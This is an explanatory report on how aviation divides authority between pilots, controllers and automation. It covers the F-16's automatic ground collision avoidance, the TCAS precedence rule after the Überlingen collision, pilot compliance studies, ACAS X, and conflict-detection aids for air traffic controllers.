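1. **Predict.** A computer model works out the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It allows for fuel, weapons, available thrust and delays in the computer itself.
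2. **Compare.** The software takes ground heights from a stored map, keeps the highest point at each distance ahead, and checks whether the predicted path clears them by a set margin.
3. **Warn.** Two arrowheads appear on the transparent display in front of the pilot and move towards each other. In the 1998 version they appeared five seconds before a recovery.
4. **Roll.** If the pilot has done nothing by the time the arrowheads meet, the autopilot rolls the aircraft until its wings are level. The 1998 version rolled at 180 degrees a second.
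5. **Pull up.** The autopilot climbs at 5 g, or as hard as the aircraft can manage at low speed.
6. **Hand back.** Once the flight path points above the terrain, the autopilot disengages. The 1998 version announced this with "You got it!"

The recovery resembles veto mode because it goes ahead unless the pilot acts. The pilot usually prevents it by flying away from the ground, which makes it unnecessary. The pilot's inaction is also easier to interpret than silence from the drone wingmen's lead, who might have been busy or cut off by jamming. If an alert pilot would certainly have pulled up by now, a pilot who hasn't probably needs help. The designers therefore had to find out when an alert pilot would have pulled up.

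### Why preventing the crash comes third

The designers ranked three requirements for the system:

1. Do no harm.
2. Do not interfere with the pilot's mission.
3. Avoid ground collisions.

Airman Magazine explains that the first means the system must not make the aircraft uncontrollable, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger. The second means pilots must still be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and keep close formation.

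Avoiding harm is the first priority because an autopilot with bad information can cause the crash it is supposed to prevent. If the sensors are wrong about which way is up, a 5-g pull could take the aircraft straight into the ground. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version of the technology, explains that the software disables itself when it can't verify the aircraft's orientation.

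Avoiding interference comes second because pilots switch off equipment that annoys them. The Navy learned this from an earlier warning system that gave false alarms in some kinds of flight. Suplisson quotes an account of pilots losing confidence in it and commonly disabling it before take-off.

If pilots switch off a system because it interrupts them too often, the loss can outweigh its better protection. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 flights would end in a crash without the system. One version acts late and prevents 98 of the crashes. Another acts earlier and could prevent all 100, but it also interrupts a lot of ordinary flying. If annoyed pilots have switched it off on three of those 100 flights, it prevents 97 crashes, one fewer than the version that acts late.

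The ranking can't be absolute, since a system that never did anything would satisfy the first two requirements. In practice, those two requirements work as limits. Skoog's briefing calls for "reasonable certainty" that a manoeuvre won't make matters worse, and interference is limited to what pilots will tolerate. Within those limits, the designers try to prevent as many crashes as they can.

### Finding the latest recovery that pilots would accept

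Between January and October 1997, test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California flew an F-16 towards the ground to find out how late they were willing to start a recovery. According to Suplisson, each pilot chose when to trigger an automatic recovery, which flew the same roll and pull every time so that the pilots' own flying didn't affect the comparison. If a pilot was comfortable with a run, the next one went lower.

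According to *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015), the pilot rated their own anxiety after each recovery, and the researchers used the rating to tell whether the pilot had started earlier or later than intended.

For each run, the researchers measured the time available, meaning the seconds left until the last moment at which the recovery would still clear the ground. They found that an alert pilot would already have acted by the time less than 1.5 seconds remained. If the automatic recovery activated earlier than that, an alert pilot might still be planning to pull up and would regard it as a nuisance activation.

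Lyons and colleagues call the interval between that line and the last possible moment the nuisance budget. For the F-16 it is a second and a half. The pilot over the flooded valley would have needed all of that time just to notice a request. The software has to begin every recovery within this interval, despite small errors in the aircraft's measured position, the terrain map and the autopilot.

Earlier systems had used height above the ground to define a nuisance, but the time left at a given height depends on how fast the aircraft is descending. In one 1998 test the aircraft was descending at about 900 feet a second, so it would have fallen 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. At 100 feet a second it would have fallen only 150 feet, so a fixed height that suited one descent rate would be far too low or far too high for the other.

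For the same reason, a safety margin uses up more of the budget in the shallow descent than in the steep one. Adding 150 feet of clearance brings the recovery forward by about a sixth of a second in the steep descent, but by the whole 1.5 seconds in the shallow one. Low flying is therefore a hard test of whether the system interferes with the pilot. On the 1998 demonstration flight, the test pilot set the minimum height to 50 feet and flew through desert hills at about 200 feet and over 500 knots, with no nuisance activation.

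The nuisance budget also explains why warnings annoy pilots. A pilot needs time to hear a warning, understand it and pull up. If that takes more than 1.5 seconds, any warning early enough to work will seem premature to an alert pilot. An automatic recovery can start later because it doesn't have to allow for reaction time, as Air Force testers pointed out in 1993.

Starting late isn't enough on its own. A gentle climb that began early could just clear the ground too, but the pilot would feel that they could have waited and pulled harder. Altunkaya and Ozkol therefore define a nuisance-free recovery by two conditions. The first concerns timing:

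lowest value of (aircraft altitude − terrain height) during the recovery = safety margin

The second condition is that at least one control must be at its permitted limit until the aircraft passes that lowest point. An all-out pull that clears a ridge by a thousand feet fails the first condition, and the gentle climb fails the second.

It is less certain that 1.5 seconds suits everyone, because the figure comes from test pilots making planned runs in one type of fighter. In 1998, the writer in the back seat put their own limit about two seconds earlier than the test pilot's. Lyons and colleagues expect the timing to be the same for all aircraft and only the strength of the manoeuvre to change, but Suplisson wants new flight tests before anyone applies the figure to transport or tanker aircraft. Testing seems safer, since crews who never fly close to mountains may have a very different idea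 of what is too early.

### What the pilot can override

Pilots insisted on having final authority over their aircraft, so the test team at first let them override a recovery at any point. The team changed its mind after testing that included the 1998 trials, with 29 flights and more than 350 test manoeuvres. Mark Skoog, who directed the tests, told the Aviation Week writer that a 0.3-second override had made an aircraft lose hundreds of extra feet of altitude.

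The team therefore blocked the pilot's roll and yaw commands, which tilt the aircraft sideways and swing its nose left or right. The pilot could still add to the system's pull-up, within the aircraft's limits. They could also disengage the system by pressing a paddle switch on the control stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

A 1995 test flight helps explain why such a short delay can matter so much. According to an analysis that Suplisson quotes, a fault made an automated bombing system start rolling the jet towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at 420 feet, and the jet got down to 290 feet before it began to climb. The pilot reacted half a second after the software. The analysis found that a recovery started then would have needed another 475 feet, taking the jet to 185 feet below ground level.

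At that speed and dive angle, a jet in a steady descent loses only about 90 feet in half a second. The actual loss was more than five times that, because the jet was rolling onto its back while pulling 5 g, which kept steepening the dive. A pilot who rolls the wrong way during a recovery creates a similar problem, because the 5-g pull no longer points away from the ground. Pulling harder usually helps when the wings are level.

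Under this arrangement the pilot can deliberately stop the recovery and take back control, but can't steer the recovery sideways. A brief movement of the stick therefore has no effect on the roll. This suits a disoriented pilot, who may believe that the wrong direction is the right one.

The evidence for the 0.3-second figure is a first-hand remark by the person in charge of the tests, without detailed results. *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, from the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, repeats the same passage without independent confirmation.

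The system now in service also has a pilot override, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The company describes a student who regained consciousness during a recovery and pulled harder, which fits the 1998 arrangement for pitch. Lockheed Martin doesn't say whether roll and yaw are still locked.

### Trust and the safety record

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards about why they trusted the system. The main reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably, could use the arrowheads to anticipate it, and recognised the manoeuvre, a wings-level pull that pilots learn in training. These interviews are useful for designers, but they don't measure how common each view was. Test pilots also know the system far better than most people who have to rely on it.

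The designers aimed for a system that could have prevented up to 98 per cent of past accidents. According to Suplisson, testers sorted the F-16's ground collisions into nine categories, flew 48 test flights across them, and concluded that the software would have saved the pilot and aircraft in 98 per cent of the accidents. This estimate assumes that the system was fitted, working and switched on. The full test programme, which ended in 2010, included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries, none of which failed, Airman Magazine reports.

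The Air Force began fitting the system to its F-16s in 2014. The two most recent counts of the results are both undated:

| Source | Aircraft saved | Pilots saved |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | 11 | 12 |
| Lockheed Martin | 12 | 13 |

AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the official count. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, reports a higher figure that may include a later save.

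Counting saves partly depends on judging what would otherwise have happened, so earlier losses provide a useful comparison. Between 2000 and 2013, the US military lost 17 F-16s in crashes that Suplisson's sources consider preventable by Auto GCAS. At that rate, it would lose 12 in about ten years. The counts are therefore plausible and don't look inflated by recoveries that the pilots would have managed anyway. The FAA VAIL Project reports that the F-16 had no such accident in the first eight years after the system was installed, but it gives no flying hours.

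The F-35 also received the automatic ground collision avoidance system in 2019. The US Navy wrote in its 2026 budget request that the system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin fitting it to those aircraft. Israel's F-16s are due to get it soon, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

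### Crashes it can't prevent

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off. The 1998 version also went into standby when the pilot lowered the landing gear or opened the refuelling door, so it offered no protection on final approach.

Pilots may also rely on the system too much. Lyons and colleagues worry that a pilot who expects it to step in will fly more aggressively, or use the arrowheads to judge how much closer to the ground they can go. They don't report having seen this happen. It would be hard to detect from the number of saves, because rescuing a reckless pilot would also count as a save.

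The manoeuvre can save a jet only if it still responds to its controls and has enough speed to climb. The 1998 version called out "Power! Power!" when speed was too low, but it left the throttle to the pilot, who might be unconscious. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, a study of certification for light aircraft, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) likewise don't expect such a system to rescue an aircraft that is already out of control.

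The recovery can also be rough. On the 1998 flight, the test pilot triggered a recovery that threw a spare data cartridge, larger than a videotape, out of its case and against the canopy. The cartridge then slammed down between the two cockpits. Skoog warned the writer that pilots would bang their heads.

The system is not completely free of nuisance activations in military use either. Suplisson reports that testers found it "nuisance-free", but LeClair and colleagues, whose team helped test it on the F-16 and F-35, expect some because of the limits of the technology and the demands of combat.

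### Why a choice of tactics is different

Pilots who insist on final authority have accepted software that takes the controls from them, mainly because they agree with its goal. A pilot on a normal flight doesn't want to hit the ground, so the software, unlike the robot in Milli and colleagues' model, doesn't have to infer what the pilot wants. The lead's goal is less certain when a drone wingman meets an intruder. The lead may want the drone to chase the intruder, protect another aircraft, save fuel or stay hidden, and may change priorities within a minute.

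Engineers can also calculate the last safe moment. The aircraft's performance and the shape of the ground determine when a recovery will stop working, and test pilots could show how long before that point an alert person would act. In tactical decisions, options usually disappear one at a time and experienced pilots may disagree about which to choose, so researchers would struggle to find an equivalent of the 1.5-second line. Without one, a wingman can't treat the lead's silence as a sign that something is wrong.

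The intervention is also short. In the calculations, Suplisson assumes that it lasts less than ten seconds, after which the pilot has the aircraft back and can usually continue the same mission. A lead can't reverse a wingman's tactical choice so easily. If the drone has left its station to follow an intruder, it may be miles away when the lead next looks at the display, and if it has fired a missile, taking back control won't undo the launch.

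The F-16's recovery is easy to recognise because it has only one manoeuvre, but this matters less than the agreed goal. Slower aircraft can't always climb over a mountain, so the FAA VAIL Project gives them at least three escapes: climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right. The software has to choose one, but a pilot about to hit a mountain will rarely object to its choice of direction. The pilot would have good reason to object if the turn led into airspace full of parachutists, so the software would need information about the airspace or a way to get it from the pilot in time.

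An air force could therefore give a drone wingman this kind of authority to avoid terrain without letting it choose its own tactics. The air force would still have to find out how late the lead wants the drone to act. The 1997 tests can't show this because those pilots judged the danger from inside the aircraft, while a lead would be watching the drone on a display.

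## Settling conflicting orders in advance: midair collision avoidance

Unlike terrain, another aircraft can move into a pilot's escape path. Two crews on a collision course therefore have to move in different directions, and they have no time to discuss it. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) chooses the directions and gives each crew an instruction, called a resolution advisory, which the pilots normally fly by hand. Crews also take orders from air traffic controllers, so aviation has had to settle whether they obey TCAS or the controller when the two conflict.

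### How two computers choose opposite directions

TCAS sends out radio signals, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply. From the replies it works out each aircraft's distance, altitude and closing speed, and from these the time left before the closest approach:

time left = distance / closing speed

Two aircraft seven nautical miles apart and closing at 700 knots have 36 seconds before they meet. Above 20,000 feet, TCAS issues a traffic advisory when 48 seconds remain, according to *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200*, the US Federal Aviation Administration's study of the Überlingen collision. This advisory tells the crew to look for the other aircraft and be ready. The resolution advisory follows when 35 seconds remain.

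According to a regional advisory from ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, if both aircraft carry TCAS, their computers coordinate over a data link. Each computer predicts whether climbing or descending would leave more room, picks one, and sends the other a message ruling out the same direction. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher transponder address switches. The address is unrelated to which aircraft is better placed to climb, but the rule works because both computers already contain it.

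Pilots should start to respond to a TCAS instruction within five seconds and then climb or descend at 1,500 feet a minute. If that isn't enough, TCAS can increase the rate to 2,500 feet a minute or reverse the directions of both aircraft.

The controller has no part in this exchange. Suppose the computers have instructed aircraft A to climb and aircraft B to descend, and a controller tells A to descend. If A's crew obey the controller, both aircraft descend. A would be safer ignoring both instructions and staying level, because B would still be moving away.

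### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both were at 36,000 feet, on paths that crossed almost at right angles near Lake Constance. They collided, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft.

One controller in Zurich was handling all the traffic from two workstations ten feet apart. Maintenance work had disabled the visual conflict warning and the main telephone system. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger and called three times but couldn't get through.

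The sequence below comes from the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the report by Germany's air accident investigators.

| Seconds left | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory | |
| 43 | | | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet |
| 36 | Pilot begins to descend; in the same second, advisory to climb | Advisory to descend; captain complies about two seconds later | |
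| 33 | Copilot points out the advisory; instructor answers that the controller is guiding them down | | |
| 30 | Pilot pulls back, and the descent stops steepening | | |
| 29 | | | Repeats the order to descend |
| 27 | Pilot pushes forward again | | |
| 22 | | Advisory to descend faster | |
| About 20 | | | Reports the traffic on the Tupolev's right; it is on the left |
| 13 | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" | Busy at the other workstation |
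| 8 | Advisory to climb faster; copilot again points it out | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

The controller's order reached the Tupolev seven seconds before the advisory, and the pilot was already carrying out the order when the advisory came. Following the advisory would have meant reversing a manoeuvre the crew had just begun. The copilot who objected had no official function on that flight. The airline's documents named the pilot in the left seat as commander, while the aviation ministry's named the instructor in the right seat.

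The Tupolev's crew had been discussing the Boeing for more than a minute and a half. They had it in sight, and their display showed it at their own altitude, but they didn't know that its crew had an advisory to descend. The controller didn't know about either advisory and gave the Boeing no order. The Boeing's captain was alone at the controls when the advisory came because the copilot had just left for the lavatory.

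The report's appendices, which open with *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*, include objections from three governments. Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had a real chance to avoid the collision because they were on the same radio frequency and could hear the Tupolev being told to descend. That would have been hard for a pilot who had seconds to match a call sign to a display symbol and was following the advisory. Switzerland pointed out that the Tupolev was still descending at about 1,900 feet a minute when it passed through its assigned 35,000 feet. It also cited a simulation in which the first advisories would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed them accurately.

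TCAS could in principle reverse its advisories, but it didn't do so here. The version then in use worked poorly when two aircraft were descending together at nearly the same height. A later version, 7.1, improved the logic for this case.

### Two crews with different rules

Each crew did roughly what its training required. The FAA quotes the Tupolev's manual, which called the correct execution of controllers' instructions "the most important tool" and TCAS "an additional instrument". The Boeing operator's manual required pilots to follow the advisory. The manufacturer's guide described TCAS as a backup to air traffic control, but elsewhere told pilots to follow advisories that contradicted a controller. The BFU concluded that the rules, from ICAO's down to the airlines', were incomplete and partly contradictory.

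The planes collided because one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS. Either rule would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed it. If the controller had taken precedence, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet while the Tupolev descended, and they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart. If TCAS had taken precedence, half a minute of climbing and descending at the standard rate would have put roughly 1,500 feet between them.

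The same thing had nearly happened in Japan on 31 January 2001. A controller confused two flight numbers and told a climbing Boeing 747 to descend when he meant to instruct a DC-10. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The 747's crew kept following the controller's order and the DC-10's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The pilots could see each other's aircraft, and the 747 dived under the DC-10 just before their paths crossed. Nine people on the 747 were seriously injured. Japanese investigators asked ICAO to stress that pilots must always comply with TCAS advisories, but their recommendations came out a few weeks after Überlingen.

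*Review of the BFU Überlingen Accident Report* (Johnson, 2004) found that the Swiss air traffic organisations had also missed chances to learn from two earlier incidents with similarities to the collision.

### The precedence rule and its exceptions

The BFU asked ICAO in October 2002 to give resolution advisories priority over controllers' instructions, and ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003. A pilot must now respond to an advisory at once, even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, and must not manoeuvre in the opposite direction. Switzerland's aviation regulator, FOCA, repeats this duty in *Resolution advisories* (2025).

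The main argument for choosing the computer is that it issues an advisory only when the controller's separation has apparently failed. The BFU added that a crew who stopped to clarify the situation with the controller could run out of time to escape. The two computers also exchange their choices, while a controller sees the aircraft on a radar picture that is several seconds old and may be talking to only one of the crews.

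Pilots need not follow an advisory if doing so would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over it. American practice also lets a crew decline if they have definitely identified the other aircraft by eye and can keep clear of it. This is risky because the aircraft they see may not be the one that triggered the advisory, and the international pilots' association warns against confusing the two. A crew that declines is still banned from manoeuvring opposite to the advisory. This limits the danger, since the other aircraft is probably already escaping in that direction.

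Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller in turn must not try to change the aircraft's flight path until the crew reports that the conflict is over. The rule's weakness is that it doesn't apply until the crew makes the first report. At Überlingen the Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it, only 13 seconds before the collision. The BFU therefore also recommended that aircraft send advisories to the controller automatically.

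### How often pilots follow advisories

Transponders can transmit advisories to ground radar, so researchers can check whether pilots follow the rule. Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) did this for EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*. They used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They examined 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, but 144 lacked the detail needed to judge the pilots' response.

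In the best-known result, pilots followed 38 per cent of the advisories and flew opposite to 34 per cent. Those figures come from a strict test of the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory. The researchers also checked at 12 seconds, and later added a second test that allowed for what the aircraft was doing when the advisory arrived.

| Response | Strict test, 8 seconds | Strict test, 12 seconds | Adjusted test, 8 seconds |
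|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% |
| No measurable response | Not separated | Not separated | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 17% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% |

A pilot who takes the permitted five seconds to react and then accelerates at the expected rate needs another 3.1 seconds to go from level flight to 1,500 feet a minute. Even this expected response takes 8.1 seconds, slightly longer than the eight seconds available.

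The strict test is even harder to pass in an aircraft that is already climbing. Suppose it is climbing at 2,100 feet a minute when TCAS issues an advisory to level off. After five seconds of reaction time and three of correct flying, it is still climbing at about 650 feet a minute. The strict test counts this as an opposite response, even though the pilot is doing what the advisory requires. About nine in ten of the "opposite" responses were to level-off advisories. The adjusted test counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed the vertical speed the wrong way, so the figure falls from 34 per cent to 1 per cent.

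Part of the improvement at 12 seconds is real, and part comes from a change in the sample, because advisories that ended sooner dropped out. The timing is also approximate. *What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), an earlier summary, explains that the radar could receive an advisory up to three seconds late. Some crews who seemed to have eight seconds may have had 11, which makes the strict test a little less unfair than it looks.

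Other summaries differ slightly. FlightGlobal reported 1,184 advisories, with 33 per cent flown in the opposite direction, because it used the first edition, published before the researchers removed duplicates. IFATCA, the controllers' federation, quoted the 38 and 34 per cent figures and called the trend alarming. These figures are a poor guide to how many pilots defy an advisory.

Even under the adjusted test, compliance with the most urgent advisories was poor. Eight seconds after TCAS called for a climb or descent, only about 31 per cent of crews were following the advisory properly, while 39 per cent were responding too weakly, 23 per cent had made no measurable response and 3 per cent were going the wrong way. At 12 seconds, compliance was still around a third or less.

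The 53 crews whose situation was most like the Tupolev's were already descending when they received an advisory to climb. After eight seconds, a quarter were following it properly, 58 per cent were responding weakly, and only one had steepened its descent.

A pilot who responds weakly to an advisory isn't necessarily refusing it. The Boeing's captain at Überlingen started down about two seconds after the advisory but took another 12 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute. At eight seconds, the strict test would probably have marked him as not following.

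Michalski and Drozdowski also looked at how close the aircraft came in encounters where they passed within one nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. The average vertical gap was 407 feet when pilots followed an advisory to descend, 295 feet when they responded too weakly, and 60 feet when they did the opposite. These averages are based on 4, 12 and 2 cases respectively, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size.

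Some aircraft could not have received a resolution advisory. In a two-week sample of about 122,000 airline flights, TCAS was out of service on 1.4 per cent and set to give only traffic advisories on another 0.6 per cent, probably often because the crew had selected that mode by mistake.

### Pilots in a simulator

Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, had airline pilots fly a simulator in a busy stream of arrivals into Dallas-Fort Worth, under a controller's direction. They urged the pilots to use their best judgement. The pilots complied fully with the advisory in 68 per cent of runs, and on average they complied for 96.6 per cent of the time it lasted.

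If both figures cover the same runs, pilots who fell short of full compliance still complied for about 89 per cent of the time, so most lapses were brief. This looks much better than the radar results, but the simulator study tracked compliance throughout the advisory, while the radar study measured it at a fixed moment. The simulator pilots also knew that researchers were watching.

Changing the traffic display made no significant difference to compliance, but training helped. According to *Training pilots for collision avoidance within a realistic operating context*, pilots complied more after practising in a simulator where TCAS and the controller gave conflicting information. Such practice is closer to the Tupolev crew's problem than a drill with TCAS instructions alone. Training matters all the more because pilots get so little practice in the air, with only one advisory for every 6,567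 flight hours in the European data.

Pilots also have some reason to doubt advisories. About two-thirds of those in the European study were instructions to level off, which TCAS typically issues when two aircraft are climbing or descending quickly toward assigned altitudes 1,000 feet apart. Both crews may intend to stop in time, so the advisory seems unnecessary to them. IATA, the airlines' trade association, recommends that pilots slow their climb or descent to 1,500 feet a minute or less in the last 1,000 feet before an assigned altitude, when it is safe and practical. This should prevent some of these advisories and make the remaining ones easier to take seriously.

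### Letting the autopilot fly the advisory

Airbus gave its A380 and A350 airliners an autopilot that can fly resolution advisories. According to 50SkyShades' *Risks from in flight pilot error persist*, it did so partly because it was concerned that pilots would respond too slowly or wrongly. *Can we automate compliance to Collision Avoidance resolution advisories?* (Pritchett, 2014) explains that if the autopilot is on when an advisory requires a change of vertical speed, it makes the change without waiting for the pilot.

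This should save most of the five seconds allowed for a human to react and get rid of responses that are too weak or too strong. In Pritchett and Fleming's experiments, it increased the number of runs with full compliance. But it greatly reduced the share of time that pilots complied with crossing climb advisories, which require an aircraft to climb through the other's altitude.

A likely explanation is that a crossing climb looks wrong to the pilot, who sees traffic above and feels the aircraft start to climb towards it. A pilot flying by hand may comply hesitantly, but one who distrusts what the autopilot is doing can switch it off and abandon the manoeuvre. *Attempting to automate compliance to aircraft collision avoidance advisories*, a later simulator study, treats the pilot's decision about when to disengage the automation as the central issue.

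The function wouldn't necessarily have saved the aircraft at Überlingen. In the same second that the climb advisory arrived, the Tupolev's pilot switched off the autopilot's pitch control to obey the controller, so the autopilot could not have flown the climb.

Auto GCAS avoids much of this trouble by acting so late that an alert pilot would already have pulled up. TCAS has to issue its advisories earlier to leave time for two human crews to respond. If every aircraft flew TCAS advisories automatically, designers could delay them and spare pilots some of the unnecessary ones, but many aircraft still depend on a pilot's slower reaction.

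### ACAS X

TCAS chooses its advisories by following a long set of rules that engineers wrote and adjusted by hand, and it predicts the aircraft's paths by assuming that pilots will respond in a standard way. Its intended successor, ACAS X, instead treats the encounter as a Markov decision process, the method also used in the revised Friday office assistant. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2012), by Mykel Kochenderfer, Jessica Holland and James Chryssanthacopoulos, describes the approach.

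Designers first build a model of how aircraft might move and how pilots might respond, including the chance that a pilot reacts late. They then assign a cost to each bad outcome. A near-collision costs the most, but issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory also costs something. A computer on the ground works backwards from the closest approach and stores the expected cost of each possible advisory in each situation. In flight, ACAS X estimates which situations it might be in and chooses the advisory with the lowest average:

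expected cost = sum over situations of (probability of the situation × stored cost of the advisory)

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. With no advisory, the chance of a near-collision is 0.05 per cent, so the expected penalty is 5 points. An advisory to climb would cut the chance to 0.01 per cent, but the expected penalty, including 10 points for the advisory itself, would be 11. ACAS X therefore issues no advisory. A few seconds later, the chance has risen to 0.3 per cent without an advisory and 0.03 per cent with one. The expected penalty is now 30 points without the advisory and 13 with it, so ACAS X issues it. The stored penalties in the real system also account for the option of waiting and issuing an advisory later.

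Designers can therefore reduce unnecessary advisories by penalizing them more heavily, then use risk-ratio tests and mathematical checks of the system's logic to see how much safety they have given up. The airliner version sends the same kind of coordination messages as TCAS, so an aircraft using it and one using TCAS can still choose opposite directions. The precedence rule applies to both systems, and with either one, some pilots respond weakly or not at all. IATA planned to add measures based on EUROCONTROL's adjusted test to its data service in 2025 to help airlines find such responses in their own flight recordings.

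Another version, ACAS Xu, is for larger uncrewed aircraft. It can call for turns as well as climbs and descents, and the aircraft can carry out the manoeuvre without waiting for a remote pilot. This would recreate the Überlingen problem for a lead with two drone wingmen. If the drones' systems have coordinated turns away from each other and the lead orders one drone back, that drone needs a rule, set before take-off, for whether to follow the lead or the collision avoidance system.

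Standards bodies in the United States and Europe published the specification for the airliner version in 2018 and the one for ACAS Xu in 2020. In 2026 most airliners still carry TCAS, and no regulator appears to have ordered airlines to replace it.

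## Approving or rejecting advice: automation in air traffic control

Collision avoidance computers act in the last half-minute before two aircraft meet. Air traffic controllers work on the same problem several minutes earlier, so they usually have time to consider a proposal from software and turn it down.

A controller must notice when two aircraft will come too close, choose a solution such as a turn or a change of altitude, instruct a pilot, and check that the aircraft complies. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) write in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* that no system in operation anywhere makes these decisions for controllers or suggests what to do.

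| Step | What software does today | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a conflict | Predicts flight paths and flags pairs that may come too close | Controller judges whether to act |
| Choose a solution | Nothing in routine use | Controller |
| Issue the instruction | May carry it as a text message | Controller |
| Check compliance | May warn if an aircraft strays | Controller |

ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that relies on hand-written rules of thumb, comes closest to being an exception. Software that proposes solutions has therefore had to be tested in simulators.

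### A conflict four minutes away

Suppose two airliners are cruising at 450 knots at the same altitude, about 47 nautical miles apart, on tracks that cross at right angles. Controllers must keep them at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. If nobody acts, the airliners will break the 5-mile limit in four minutes and then reach the crossing point at the same time.

The controller can turn one aircraft to pass behind the other. Because their speeds are equal, the smallest turn that keeps them 5 miles apart is given by:

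sin(turn / 2) = 5 / current distance in nautical miles

| Time since the alert | Distance apart | Turn needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47 miles | 12° |
| 1 minute | 37 miles | 16° |
| 2 minutes | 26 miles | 22° |
| 3 minutes | 16 miles | 37° |
| 3 minutes 30 seconds | 10 miles | 58° |

Delay does little harm for the first two minutes, but the harm then climbs steeply. *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, by Mercer, Gabets and colleagues, reports a NASA simulation in which controllers took about 45 seconds on average to issue an instruction after software showed them a conflict. If the pilot takes another 30 seconds to reply and turn, the aircraft is on its new heading after 75 seconds and needs a turn of about 17 degrees. If the software had sent the instruction at once, the turn would have been about 14 degrees.

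Asking the controller therefore adds three degrees to a turn, a small increase for the chance to catch a mistake. If the controller is busy with something else for the first two minutes, the turn grows to about 45 degrees. To keep it below 60, the controller has to start on the problem within about 2 minutes 15 seconds of the alert. Controllers often work in pairs, one giving instructions and the other planning, so an escalation rule could send a request unanswered after a minute to the second controller, well before that limit.

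### What happens when the software misses a conflict

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, tested experienced controllers in a simulation of "free flight", a proposed system in which pilots would share more of the decisions. Reliable conflict-detection software improved the controllers' performance and reduced their workload. In a second experiment, the software was inaccurate, and the controllers were worse at detecting a particular conflict than when they worked without the software.

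In *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure*, Bowden, Gegoff and colleagues (2025) found a problem with letting software point things out but leaving the solution to people. They gave 192 people a simulated control task with one or both of two aids. One aid highlighted conflicts and near misses, and the other resolved conflicts by itself. Each participant experienced a single failure.

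| Aids provided | What failed | Share of people who missed the failure, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic resolution | Resolution | – |
| Both | Resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 points higher |
| Highlighting | Highlighting | 42 points higher |

The people with the least automation did worst. Bowden and colleagues think these people relied too heavily on the highlighting to tell them where to look. The National Academies concluded that AI is least risky when it helps people understand events. This conclusion needs qualifying, because such an aid also draws people's attention away from whatever it fails to mark.

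Even an aid that works can distract a controller. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) looked at cases from 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden came too close although the detection tool had worked as designed. They suggest that examining the tool's candidate conflicts may take time away from the controller's own search.

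The NASA simulation took this much further. Eight retired controllers, averaging 25 years' experience, worked a sector. In some runs, the radar display hid all traffic until the software found a conflict. In others, the controllers watched the traffic and found conflicts themselves. The table compares the hour-long runs.

| Measure | Software found the conflict | Controller found the conflict |
|---|---|---|
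| Instructions issued within 30 seconds | 51% | 53% |
| Average time to issue an instruction | 45 seconds | 68 seconds |
| Average time to answer a question about the traffic | 7.1 seconds | 6.1 seconds |

The difference in the second row isn't statistically significant. Controllers reported less workload when the software did the searching, and they answered questions about the traffic with similar accuracy either way. Mercer and colleagues had earlier analysed these runs together with shorter ones and found that controllers who did their own searching responded within 30 seconds more often, so the evidence is mixed.

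Once a controller had turned an aircraft out of danger, the conflict was over and the display went blank, hiding the aircraft the controller still had to turn back on course. Controllers could restore the traffic to the screen manually, but a few found this cumbersome.

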